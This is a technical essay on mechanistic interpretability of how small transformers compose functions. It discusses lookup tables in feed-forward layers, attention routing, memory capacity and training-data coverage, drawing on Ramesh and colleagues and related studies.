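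A permutation needs a different mechanism, because only attention can move tokens between positions. The feed-forward layer could at most help determine which position to copy from. The split of work between attention and feed-forward layers in Theorem C.1 therefore applies to bijections, not permutations.

### The number of hidden units

The main design has 210 pairs of function and data token, so the table needs 210 hidden units. Ramesh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of different sizes and found that the models needed about 500 hidden units for good accuracy. They consider this "not too far" from 210 and conjecture that the additional units make training easier.

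The comparison is weaker evidence for a table than it looks, because the team varied two things at once. Every network had four times as many hidden units as residual stream coordinates, so a network with 210 hidden units would have had only about 53 coordinates, fewer than the 72 needed to give every token and position its own. The smaller networks may have failed because they had too few coordinates rather than too few table entries. Varying the hidden units while holding the coordinates at 120 would separate the two explanations.

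For whole compositions, the cost of a table grows much faster. If any of the 21 functions can stand in any of L slots, a table of complete chains needs 21ᴸ × 10 units:

| Functions in the chain | Units for single steps | Units for complete chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 210 | 4,410 |
| 3 | 210 | 92,610 |
| 5 | 210 | 40,841,010 |

Each further slot multiplies the last column by 21, but the middle column doesn't change because the model can use the same 210 entries at every step. (The width of a one-layer network that stores all chains is exponential in the length of the chain. For a fixed length, it grows only as a power of the number of functions, although Ramesh and colleagues call it exponential in that number.) The 12-layer network has 12 × 480 = 5,760 hidden units, so at one unit per entry it couldn't hold even the 31,250 entries for in-order compositions.

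### Storing more facts than there are units

These counts assume that each entry has its own unit. A network can also spread each entry over many units, and then the number of units no longer strictly limits the number of entries.

The simplest case is a single matrix that stores N associations as a sum of products, M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Multiplying it by one of the keys gives

M kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

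The first term is the stored value, and the sum is interference from the others. If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, the interference is zero, but a space with d dimensions can hold only d such vectors. Random unit vectors are only nearly perpendicular, with dot products of around 1/√d. If every association has a different random output vector, each of the other associations changes the score of a given wrong answer by about 1/d. These changes have random signs, so they partly cancel, and N of them add up to about √N/d. The right answer scores about 1, so the matrix can store far more than d associations, up to somewhat below d².

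Interference is worse when pairs share outputs. In the main design, each of the 21 bijections maps exactly one data token to each output, so 21 of the 210 pairs share each answer. The interference on a wrong answer is around √(21/d). For keys with 120 coordinates that is 0.42, too much for reliable recall by this simple sum. For keys with 480 coordinates, the size of the network's hidden layer, it is 0.21. More hidden units would therefore help even if no unit were dedicated to a particular pair. This estimate assumes that the hidden layer gives the pairs unrelated patterns of activity, which a trained network may not do.

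Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the number of associations a single matrix or a two-matrix feed-forward layer can store grows in proportion to its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact from its subject and relation, a task much like looking up a data token under a function, if either the feed-forward layer or the attention layer has enough weights. Attention's value matrices can store facts as well as route them, so capacity alone doesn't show that a trained model keeps its functions in the feed-forward layers.

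With dense storage, the 12-layer network isn't obviously too small to memorise the results of whole chains. Specifying one of the 10! possible bijections on ten data tokens takes about 22 bits, so the results of all 3,125 in-order compositions take about 68,000 bits, and the network has around two million weights. The case against memorised chains therefore rests on the model's success outside its training set.

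### Table or calculation?

Both kinds of storage retrieve answers learned in training, but a feed-forward layer can also compute an answer by a rule. Either method works for the mappings S and W. If a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, then S adds 1 and W changes the sign, in arithmetic that wraps around after 2. On a circle with a at 0°, b at 120° and c at 240°, S is a rotation by 120° and W is a reflection that leaves a in place. A network that represented the letters as points on this circle could apply S without a separate entry for each letter.

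The best-known example of a network that learned such a rule is in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the sum starts again from 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first learned only those pairs. Much later in training, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too.

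Nanda and colleagues found that the network converted each number into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. For a frequency w, which is a multiple of 2π/113, the familiar identity

cos(w(m + n)) = cos(wm) cos(wn) − sin(wm) sin(wn)

turns the waves for two numbers m and n into a wave for their sum. A similar identity for the sine supplies the other half. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(m + n − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right sum. At the lowest frequency the neighbouring candidates score 0.998, so the lead is tiny. But the wrong answers that come close at one frequency score poorly at others, and the sum over several frequencies picks out the right one.

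The identity requires products, which a feed-forward layer with ReLU doesn't compute exactly. It can approximate the product uv with four hidden units, because |u + v| − |u − v| has the same sign as uv and its size grows with the smaller of the two factors. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. These units respond to a wave that runs through all the numbers rather than representing a particular pair.

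Testing a model on pairs of function and input that were left out of training can show whether a layer looks up answers in a table or calculates them. Suppose the table for S and W lacks the unit (c, W). No other key has a positive dot product with c + W, so the layer adds nothing to the residual stream. The tokens c and W then get a probability of 0.32 each, and the right answer, b, gets 0.12. A layer that computes W as a reflection would still produce b, provided it has learned where c lies on the circle.

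Success on unseen pairs is evidence that a network computes the function only if a lookup table would have failed on them. When similar inputs have similar outputs, a table with loosely matching keys can return the answer for a neighbouring entry and often be right. In modular addition, that answer would be wrong, because changing either number by 1 always changes the sum. Failure on unseen pairs does not prove that the network uses a table, since it may compute by a rule that is wrong outside its training data. It therefore helps to examine the network's activations as well, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed individual frequencies from them and measured the effect on the network's answers.

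Ramesh and colleagues' experiments don't include a test of this kind. They hold out compositions of functions, but never a single function's output for a particular token. Their 100,000 training sequences contain three million applications of a function to a token. Excluding the identity function, each pair of function and token appears around 12,000 times on average.

The task Ramesh and colleagues use would also be poorly suited to detecting calculation, because a bijection drawn at random almost certainly has no short rule to discover. One example they print sends token 1 to 10, token 2 to 4 and token 3 to 6. For any given numbering of the tokens, only 40 of the 3,628,800 bijections on ten tokens have the form "multiply by a constant and add another", modulo 10. If training left out one of a bijection's ten entries, a model could fill the gap by elimination, because each output occurs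 exactly once, but if two were missing, the data would not determine which output belongs to which input.

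## Do trained models divide the work this way?

Theorem C.1 shows that a one-layer transformer can divide the work between attention and a lookup table. Ramesh and colleagues looked for the same division in networks they had trained on bijections in the step-by-step format. They examined the attention maps, the token embeddings and the predictions read off between layers.

### Reading off predictions between layers

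A transformer's final matrix can be applied to the residual stream at any point to get a prediction. Ramesh and colleagues did this after every attention layer and every feed-forward layer of a 12-layer network trained on 100 random in-order compositions, averaging the accuracy over 1,000 data strings and 200 compositions. In the last few layers, accuracy jumped after feed-forward layers and rarely rose after attention layers. In a one-layer network, it did not rise until the feed-forward layer.

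One figure caption in the appendix states that accuracy rises sharply after an attention layer in networks of every size, but the text beside it and the main part of the paper attribute the rise to the feed-forward layers. The caption is most likely a mistake, perhaps left over from the paper's first version, whose abstract emphasized the attention layers.

The hypothesis predicts these jumps. In the running example, the residual stream at position 5 contains a + S after attention. The final matrix gives a and S the same top score, and nothing raises the score of b until the feed-forward layer adds it.

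But attention might have already found the answer, b, and written it in coordinates that the final matrix doesn't use. Accuracy would then also jump after the feed-forward layer, even if that layer merely copied b into the right coordinates. Ramesh and colleagues call their method a linear probe, but that term usually means a classifier trained on the activations, which could find the answer in any coordinates. A separate probe trained after each layer would show whether attention had already found the answer, but they report none.

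In deeper networks, accuracy rises more gradually across layers. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that these networks spread the functions over several layers. An attention head would then determine whether the prompt names a function stored in the next feed-forward layer and, if so, send the data token through it. If layer 10 held function S and layer 11 held function W, accuracy for each function would jump once, but the average over many functions would rise in steps. The published curves are averages over compositions, so they don't show whether different layers hold different functions or every layer contributes a little to every function.

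### Attention maps and embeddings

To see where attention goes, Ramesh and colleagues trained a one-layer network on 50 random in-order compositions. They kept the task tokens of a prompt fixed, drew 1,000 data strings and averaged the attention weights. Each position that generates a result attended to two tokens, the task token for the current step and the data token to transform. The averaged attention maps were identical for other choices of task tokens, as expected if the network selects by position.

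Attention maps are usually poor evidence of what causes a prediction, because a head can attend to a token without copying anything from it that affects the output. This is less of a problem in a one-layer network, where the vector at the task token's position depends only on that token and its position, and can affect the answer only through attention. Changing the task token in the prompt is therefore an intervention on what attention copies, and the network's output changes as it should.

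The maps also help fill the gap in the readout evidence, at least for one layer. If the attention weights are the same for every input, the attention layer's output is the sum of a contribution from the task token and one from the data token. As the previous section showed with S and W, no such sum can give the right answer for every pair of function and input, whatever coordinates it uses. A trained probe would therefore fail after the attention layer too, and the feed-forward layer has to combine the two tokens. This argument requires constant attention weights, and an average over 1,000 inputs could hide some variation. It also doesn't extend to deeper networks, where a later head can form its query from a residual stream that already contains the task token.

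The embeddings are the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. Ramesh and colleagues took the dot products between all pairs of embeddings and found that task tokens are perpendicular to data tokens, as in their construction, except for five tokens that stand for the identity function. But two random vectors of length 1 in 120 dimensions have a dot product of about 0.09, so a few dozen embeddings would be nearly perpendicular even without training.

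Training could also separate the two groups for a reason unrelated to looking up functions. The network uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its final predictions, and it has to learn to predict task tokens at the start of the sequence and data tokens later. This may also explain why functions from the same slot have similar embeddings in networks trained only on in-order compositions, since the network has to treat all of them as likely candidates for that slot.

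### One addition module for numbers and variables

A more direct test is to give a feed-forward layer exactly what attention is supposed to deliver and see whether it produces the answer. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) does this with a two-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. The prompt can give each number directly or through one of twelve variables. For example, it might assign values with the pairs `c 1`, `f 17` and `a 42` and end with `+ f 19 =`, so the answer is 17 + 19 = 36. Random padding varies the positions of the assignments, so the network can't find them by absolute position.

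The network has one attention head per layer and a single feed-forward layer with 512 hidden units, which comes after the second attention layer. Exoo and colleagues removed the other feed-forward layer because the task didn't require it.

The researchers kept two kinds of prompt out of training. The first used about 30% of the 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, which were left out in every form. For example, if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The second had certain variables in one of the two operand positions. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the missing variable positions.

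It solves the example in three steps:

1. In the first attention layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, so the position of 17 also receives a record of f. The = sign attends to the two operands, f and 19.
2. In the second attention layer, the record of f at the = sign matches the record of f at 17. The head attends to 17 and 19 and copies both.
3. The feed-forward layer adds the two numbers.

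Exoo and colleagues found that prompts requiring the same addition sent nearly the same vector into the feed-forward layer, whether the numbers were given directly or through variables. This vector was also nearly parallel to the sum of the vectors that the second head copies from the two numbers. Trained probes could read the answer after the feed-forward layer but not before it. For this network, that result answers the objection to a fixed readout.

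The team then left out the prompt and the attention scores. They took the embeddings of two numbers, passed each through the matrices that the second head uses for copying, and fed the sum of the outputs to the feed-forward layer. The result was right for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). The feed-forward layer can therefore do the addition once it has the operands.

The trained network executes its function without a lookup table. The inputs to its hidden units closely match the waves in a theoretical network that Andrey Gromov had designed for modular addition, and it also correctly adds pairs that were not in its training data. As in the task used by Ramesh and colleagues, the function stays the same throughout training and the output is usually absent from the prompt. Training can build such a function into the weights, and attention only has to supply its inputs.

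However, the experiment supports only part of the hypothesis. It has only one function, so attention selects the numbers and never has to select a function. A version with both addition and multiplication would test whether the feed-forward layer also responds to the function's name. The network also has only one feed-forward layer, which left few other places for the addition to happen. The same module serves both kinds of prompt, though, and the design did not force that. Most of the analysis covers a single training run.

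The order in which the network learned suggests how the two parts come to work together. In about the first 5,000 training steps, it learned to add numbers given directly. Its accuracy on variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the second head began to match them. Until about step 16,000, the first head still attended too weakly to the variable b in an operand position where b had never appeared in training. A second run went through similar stages at different times, but the variable that lagged was k.

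Exoo and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified network, why the routing can follow from the addition. If the feed-forward layer can already add, the change to the attention weights that reduces the error fastest is one that makes the = sign attend to the number with the matching variable. The network still had to see at least a quarter of all the pairs of numbers during training to generalise to the rest, and at least one prompt with two variables for every five without any.

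### Freezing and removing parts

Another way to find out what a layer does is to stop it from learning and see which tasks the network can still learn. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) compared a standard transformer with three restricted versions. The first keeps its feed-forward matrices at their random starting values, and the second does the same with its query and key matrices. The third, called MixiT, replaces the attention weights with random weights that are the same for every input.

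| Task | Standard | Frozen feed-forward | Frozen queries and keys | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a value listed in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Memorise random pairs in the weights | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |

In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the network has to return the second. An induction head can do this, and the task doesn't require trained feed-forward layers. In the memorisation task, the network has to learn 262,144 random associations. Freezing the feed-forward layers hurts performance most here. An earlier title of the paper summarised this as "Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes".

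The memorisation results are less clear-cut than that title implies. Freezing the feed-forward layers removes half of the trainable weights, so a large drop in accuracy is unsurprising. Freezing the queries and keys removes only 8% but still lowers accuracy by 31 percentage points. Per trainable weight, the network stored 1.13 bits with frozen feed-forward layers and 2.25 bits with frozen queries and keys, against 2.98 for the standard transformer. (The paper's text swaps the first two numbers, but the accuracies and weight counts in its table confirm the order given here.) Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers are crucial for memorisation but work together with attention.

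Even with frozen queries and keys, the network can learn what to select. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so training can adjust the embeddings and earlier layers to control what the random matrices select. The 97% therefore doesn't show that attention can work without this learning. Only MixiT makes attention independent of the input. It fails at retrieval but reaches 100% on addition modulo 599, where the two numbers are always in the same positions. Ramesh and colleagues' in-order task resembles that addition more than it resembles retrieval, because the one-layer network's attention maps stayed the same from prompt to prompt. A fixed pattern that depends only on position might therefore be enough for the in-order task.

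Freezing shows what a network can learn when some of its weights can't be trained, which may differ from what an unrestricted network does. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, instead removed a layer after training. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that contain a trigger token. Half the time, the trigger is followed by a token that stays the same throughout a sequence but differs between sequences. The other half, it is followed by a noise token common to all sequences. The network has to use earlier parts of the prompt to predict the first kind of token, but its weights can store the fixed association between the trigger and the noise token.

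The full network gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, in line with its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the network gave the correct token from the prompt a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had attended only to places where the correct token followed the trigger, and the feed-forward layer had supplied the noise. The network learned the noise association before it learned to look back at the prompt. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia-1B, an open language model, after replacing feed-forward weights with a simpler approximation. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30.

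In the trigger task, removing the feed-forward layer helps because the prompt already contains the answer, so attention only has to copy it and the model has no function to apply. Copying is not enough in the task of Ramesh and colleagues, because the answer b may not appear in the prompt, and if it does, nothing marks it as the answer.

The split also depends on which layers the network has. When Chen and colleagues trained a network without feed-forward layers, its attention value matrix stored the noise association instead. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) likewise found that transformers with no feed-forward layers can memorise associations, with accuracy that grows linearly with the number of weights.

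### Functions that attention carries out by moving tokens

Attention can also execute some functions. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studied a small transformer whose prompts define new functions by example. Suppose the prompt states that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, gives the example B ∗ D = pink blue pink, and asks for A ∗ B. Counting ∗ as the second symbol, the example gives the colours of the third symbol, the first and the third again, so the answer is blue red blue. In the next prompt ∗ may do something else, so the weights can't store its outputs.

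The network has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, with two layers each. It solved 94% of 2,000 new prompts. (An earlier account of the same circuit, by Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, reports 98%.) Its attention heads work on the problem from two sides:

- In the encoder, each colour receives the place that its letter has in the question. Blue receives "third" because B is the third symbol in A ∗ B, and red receives "first".
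- The decoder goes through the example's answer one colour at a time and retrieves the place that each came from. The first colour, pink, belongs to D, which is third in B ∗ D.
- An output head then matches "third" with "third", finds blue and copies it into the answer.

Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the position information of A and B on the encoder's side while holding the decoder's side fixed. The output head's attention moved to the other colour, as their account predicts, and a random shuffle of positions did not do this. Accuracy fell only to 76%, because other heads do similar work in parallel. The team also trained probes to identify the function from the network's activations, and the probes did no better than chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network applies functions without encoding what they mean.

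That conclusion is a little too strong. At each step, the decoder encodes the place from which the next colour should come, which is one entry of the function. The probes failed to find the whole function in a form that a linear classifier can read. Tang and colleagues also left the feed-forward layers out of their analysis because earlier work had found them less relevant to tasks of this type. The network has to compare the positions of D and ∗ to work out that D comes third. The team hypothesises that attention makes this comparison, but the experiments don't rule out a contribution from the feed-forward layers.

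The task favours routing because the function is new in each prompt and every colour in the answer can be copied from the prompt, so only the order has to change. The functions therefore closely resemble the permutations in Ramesh and colleagues' design, which also require attention to move tokens. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction, expecting fixed functions whose outputs are absent from the prompt to rely on dictionary-like circuits, often in feed-forward layers.

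The routing circuit also depends on where the function symbol appears. Accuracy dropped to chance when the team put the symbol before its two arguments instead of between them. However, they found the same key heads in a second network with more layers, which handled functions of up to five arguments and solved 96% of its test prompts.

### Attention weights as a code for the function

A layer with several heads can also transform the tokens it moves. In their paper *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2025), Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues show this by rearranging the formula for attention. Head h multiplies the vector x_k at position k by its value matrix and then by its output matrix. The product of these two matrices is a single matrix M_h. If a_{h,k} is the weight that head h gives to position k, the layer's output at the current position is

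Σ_k (Σ_h a_{h,k} M_h) x_k

The sum in brackets is also a single matrix, made by adding the heads' matrices in proportion to their attention weights. The same token can therefore be transformed differently depending on how strongly each head attends to it. Attention acts here as a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, because the attention weights determine the matrix applied to the token.

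The formula holds for any layer with several heads, trained or not, so it takes experiments to find out whether trained models divide the work this way. Schug and colleagues trained transformers on fuzzy logic, in which variables take values between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. Each task joins several terms with "or", and a term might be "x₁ and not x₂ and x₃ and x₄". The prompt contains example inputs with their results, and the network has to infer the function from them.

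The networks could solve new combinations of familiar terms if the prompt had enough examples, but they did worse as Schug and colleagues held out more combinations. The researchers then took the attention weight that the last position gave to itself in each head. From these weights, a simple classifier could predict which terms the function contained, even for combinations absent from training.

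This shows that the attention weights carry information about the function, but not that the network uses them to apply it. To test that, Schug and colleagues strengthened the proposed mechanism by adding a ReLU between each layer's blended value and output matrices and normalising the weights across heads. The modified network did better than the others on held-out combinations and about as well on familiar ones, which suggests that a more powerful transformation inside attention helps with composition. But a feed-forward layer also consists of two matrices with a ReLU between them, so this result is weaker evidence about what ordinary attention does. None of the networks could handle functions built from terms they had never seen.

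Fuzzy logic suits this mechanism because its functions combine the same few terms in many ways. A list of weights can represent each combination directly, whereas arbitrary bijections have no parts in common.

Even so, attention could in principle execute bijections this way. Suppose one head's matrix maps the letters as S does and another's maps them as W does. If only the first head attends to the data token a, the layer writes b, and if only the second does, it writes a. The unused head can attend to a position from which it copies nothing. A one-layer network can't use this scheme, because the queries can depend on the task token only if an earlier layer has brought it to the current position.

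The 12-layer network of Ramesh and colleagues could store all 21 functions in the 24 heads of two attention layers, because each head works with 120 / 12 = 10 coordinates, enough for one bijection on ten tokens. The jumps in accuracy after feed-forward layers are evidence against this, but only to the extent that the fixed readout is reliable. Patching the outputs of individual heads and feed-forward layers would give a more reliable answer, but Ramesh and colleagues report no such experiment.

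## Which unseen combinations of functions can a model apply, and why do written-out steps help?

If a network stores each function once and attention can select any of them, the network should also be able to apply them in combinations that never occurred in training. Ramesh and colleagues found that this depends on which compositions the training set contains and on whether the model writes out its intermediate results. Their main results for in-order compositions were:

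| Answer format | Chain | Compositions in training | Possible compositions | Accuracy on unseen ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Five bijections | 30–100 at random | 3,125 | High |
| Step by step | Five bijections | 21 with at most one function | 3,125 | Low |
| Step by step | Five bijections | The same 21 plus 10 in-order ones | 3,125 | High |
| Direct | Five bijections | 2,000 at random | 3,125 | Low |
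| Direct | Two bijections | 500 | 625 | Low |
| Direct | One bijection, one permutation | 250 | 625 | High |

The chains of two have 25 functions to choose from in each slot, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 compositions.

### What a few dozen compositions teach

Under the proposed mechanism, a network trained in the step-by-step format has to learn every function's lookup table and which task token to read at each step.

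Thirty random compositions almost always cover the lookup tables of all 20 functions. Each slot holds one of its four functions or the identity with equal probability, so a given function is missing from all n compositions with probability 0.8ⁿ. After 30 compositions, the chance that at least one of the 20 functions is missing is about 20 × 0.8³⁰, or 2.5%. After 15, it is just over one half. The networks learned all 20 functions about equally well, as expected if a single selection rule works for all of them.

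The 21 chains with at most one function cover every table, but the network trained on them fails on chains with more functions, most clearly on those with four or five. One possible reason is that the training chains don't require the network to select a function according to the step. For input x, the chain identity, identity, F, identity, identity gives x, x, F(x), F(x), F(x). A network can produce this output without applying a function to any of its own earlier results, by finding the one task token that isn't the identity and writing F(x) from that function's step onward. Nobody has shown that the trained networks use this rule, but it works for all 21 training chains and fails as soon as a chain contains two functions.

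Adding ten in-order compositions to the 21 chains gave high accuracy on nearly all 3,125 compositions. Ten random compositions on their own would miss about two of the 20 functions on average (20 × 0.8¹⁰ = 2.1). So it seems that the model learned the lookup tables from the single-function chains and that the ten longer ones were enough to teach it to select functions.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained networks on chains of exactly two, three, four or five functions. Chains of three or more were enough for the networks to learn most in-order compositions, but chains of two were not. The networks trained on two functions did well in what the team calls guided generation, which presumably means they received the correct intermediate results, but badly when they had to continue from their own outputs. Small errors at each step would explain the gap. If each step is right 90% of the time, all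 five steps are right only 59% of the time. Bijections make this worse because a one-to-one function never maps a wrong token to the right result, so an error persists unless a second mistake happens to cancel it.

The training set also affects whether networks learn short or long chains first. A network trained on the 21 single-function chains and a few others mastered short chains first. One trained on 25 random compositions did better on long chains. With 50 random compositions, there was no clear order during training, but the network still did poorly on chains with few functions. Of the 3,125 in-order compositions, 2,304 contain four or five functions and only 21 contain at most one. A random sample therefore consists mostly of long chains, which may help explain why the network trained on 25 compositions did better on them.

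### Functions in unfamiliar slots

An out-of-order composition uses the same tables as an in-order one. The one-layer construction in Theorem C.1 selects by position alone, so it would handle all 4,084,101 compositions.

Ramesh and colleagues grouped the compositions by how many functions they contained and how many of those were displaced, then tested up to 1,000 from each group. Networks trained without any out-of-order compositions failed on them. Adding 100 such compositions to the training data helped, but no training set in the experiment produced full accuracy, and accuracy fell as the chains contained more functions or more displaced ones. This decline is consistent with errors persisting through a chain of bijections, since each displaced function adds another chance of an error.

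The trained networks must therefore differ from the construction, and the difference could be in the attention or the feed-forward layers. An attention head might rely on each function's usual slot to find it, which fails when the function is displaced. Or attention might deliver the right name, but the hidden units fail to respond to it. In-order training always pairs a function with the same step, so a hidden unit could learn to respond to "step 2, function F, token a" instead of just "function F, token a". Neither problem would cause errors in training. Transferring the vector that attention delivers for F at step 2 into a prompt that needs F at step 4 would help distinguish the two explanations.

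When all five slots share the same four functions, training on a few dozen compositions again leads to high accuracy on the rest. Each function now occurs in every slot, so the network never has to use one in an unfamiliar place. Deleting the identities from a chain doesn't change its result, and once they are deleted, the 3,125 chains reduce to only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different sequences of functions.

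Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, found a similar dependence on slots in tasks where the prompt gives examples instead of names. Each task has three secret positions in a ten-bit string. The model must write the first secret bit, then whether the first two secret bits contain an odd number of ones, then the same for all three. Each step after the first combines the previous result with one more secret bit.

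In one test, the training data left out every task whose second secret position was 5, though 5 could still be the first or third. Accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. In another test, the training data left out every task that contained both 4 and 6, though each appeared with other positions. Accuracy on those tasks was 96.2%. The model could combine positions it had never seen together, but it could not use a position in a slot where that position had never appeared in training.

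### Networks without attention

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one token at a time and carries everything it needs in a fixed-size vector, with no way to look back at earlier tokens. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs of several sizes on 50 in-order compositions in the step-by-step format. An LSTM with one layer and a hidden vector of length 512 reached 99.9% on those compositions but only 20.1% on unseen ones. The best LSTM of any size reached 28.8% on unseen compositions, compared with 10% for guessing. Transformers trained on the same 50 compositions succeeded, even with a single layer.

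The team attributes the difference to attention, which fits the proposed mechanism. An attention head can use the same rule to read slot 3 whatever the other slots contain. An LSTM has to store five task tokens and six data tokens in one vector and retrieve the right ones later, and a method that works for 50 compositions may not work for others. But the comparison doesn't isolate attention, because the two architectures differ in other ways too. It also uses only one size of training set, so the LSTMs might have done better with more training compositions.

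Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs in the direct format on 250 of the 625 pairs of a permutation and a bijection. Accuracy ranged from 22.5% to 69.1%, which they count as a failure to compose. However, if these figures are averages over all 625 pairs, a network that memorised its 250 pairs and guessed on the rest with 10% accuracy would score 40% + 60% × 10% = 46%. The largest LSTM would then have had some success on unseen pairs.

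### Several functions in one pass

In the direct format, the model can't read its intermediate results back. Theorem C.2 of Ramesh and colleagues shows that a transformer can still apply three functions in a row if it has three layers. The construction splits each position vector into three parts, and each layer's attention compares only one of them. In the first part, position 4 matches position 1, in the second it matches position 2, and in the third it matches position 3. For the prompt W, S, W, a, the vector at position 4 then changes as follows:

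1. The first layer's attention adds W to a, and the feed-forward layer turns a + W into a.
2. The second layer's attention adds S, and the feed-forward layer turns a + S into b.
3. The third layer's attention adds W, and the feed-forward layer turns b + W into c.

The network outputs c without first writing out a or b. The task tokens at positions 1 to 3 match themselves in every layer, so they grow to two and then three times their original strength. The value matrices of the second and third layers correct for this by dividing by 2 and 3, respectively.

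All three feed-forward layers contain the same complete table, which they need because a vector passes through the layers only once and in a fixed order. If S were stored only in layer 1 and W only in layer 2, the network could apply S and then W, but not W and then S. A network that has to handle every order needs a copy of each function in every layer where that function might be needed. In the step-by-step format, each step starts a new pass through the same layers, so one copy of each function is enough.

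The trained 12-layer network has 5,760 hidden units, which is more than enough to store the copies, since five complete tables of 210 entries take 1,050. In-order compositions don't even require copies, because each function belongs to one slot and could be stored at one depth. Training on 2,000 of the 3,125 in-order compositions still failed, and the need for copies can't explain that failure, though it does explain why the direct format is more demanding in general.

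### Bijections with permutations and bijections with each other

The direct format did work when one function was a bijection and the other a permutation. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this is because a bijection changes the values of tokens and a permutation changes only their positions. More precisely, the order of the two makes no difference. Applying S to the string a a b gives b b c, and reversing that gives c b b. Reversing first gives b a a, and then applying S also gives c b b.

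So neither function needs the other's result. Attention can bring both task tokens to the current position in one layer. In the next layer, a head can use the permutation's name to fetch the right data token, and the feed-forward layer can look up that token's image under the bijection. This takes two layers because the second head's query depends on a task token that the first layer fetches. The team found that transformers needed at least two to three layers for this task, consistent with this estimate.

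Composing two bijections F and G is different because G takes the token F(x) as input, and that token occurs nowhere in the sequence. The training data don't determine how the network should represent that token internally. For any relabelling R of the ten tokens, the network can store R∘F instead of F and G∘R⁻¹ instead of G and get the same results. But all 50 functions have to use the same labelling, or the network can't combine them freely.

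The data do determine the answers, and without much training data. Let F₁ and F₂ be two functions for the first slot and G₁ and G₂ two for the second. Then

G₂∘F₂ = (G₂∘F₁) ∘ (G₁∘F₁)⁻¹ ∘ (G₁∘F₂)

because F₁ and G₁ cancel. Three known compositions are enough to work out the fourth, and with 500 of 625 known there are many ways to work out each of the other 125. The failure on pairs of bijections can't come from a lack of information in the training set. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that training has to solve a problem like finding a minimal set of generators for a group, which takes a very long time in general. For two functions, though, a program that knew the structure of the task could get by with the short formula above.

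### Counting the necessary compositions

Ramesh and colleagues estimate how much data each format needs by way of the coupon collector's problem. A collector draws one of F coupons at random each time and wants at least one of each. After k different coupons, the next draw is new with probability (F − k)/F, so finding a new one takes F/(F − k) draws on average. Adding these up gives an expected total of

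F × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/F)

With 20 functions as coupons, this comes to 20 × 3.598, or about 72 draws. Each composition shows five functions, so the step-by-step format needs about a fifth of that, or 14 to 15 compositions. In the direct format, the network has to learn each function separately at each of five depths, so it must see all 20 functions in each of the five slots, which takes about 100 compositions. For a chain of length L, the team concludes that the direct format needs about L times as many compositions.

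The estimate rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the compositions are a uniform random sample in which every function can appear in every slot, that attention always selects the right function, and that one occurrence of a function is enough to learn it. It also assumes that in the step-by-step format, a function learned in one slot works in all of them. The experiments with out-of-order compositions contradict this last assumption. If the network had to see each function in every slot in the step-by-step format too, it would need about 100 compositions, and that format would have no advantage in the calculation.

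The in-order design removes the difference in another way. Each function has only one slot and needs only one depth, so both formats have to cover the same 20 cases. This takes about 17 compositions on average, allowing for the identity in each slot. The step-by-step networks needed 30 to 100, which is not far above that. The direct networks still failed with 2,000 compositions, in which each function occurs about 400 times. A lack of coverage therefore doesn't explain the difference between the formats in this experiment.

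Abedsoltan and colleagues prove a bound that rests on a similar count. They consider tasks with T steps and D choices for each step, and show that a suitable learning procedure can handle all Dᵀ tasks after training on

D ln(100 D T)

random ones, given enough examples of each task. The reason for this number is easy to reconstruct. A particular choice at a particular step is missing from n random tasks with probability of at most e^(−n/D). There are D × T such choices, so at this value of n the chance that any is missing is at most 1%. For the design of Ramesh and colleagues, D and T are both 5, and the formula gives 39 compositions. That is within the range of 30 to 100 that their transformers needed, although the theorem concerns an idealised learner.

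Transformers came close to this scaling in the experiments on secret bits. With strings of 15 bits, about 122 training tasks were enough for more than 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, whether there were three secret positions or seven. Seven positions allow 6,435 possible tasks. In a second experiment, the model translated a word through a series of languages. The number of training tasks it needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, faster than the formula predicts. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest this is because errors accumulate along the series.

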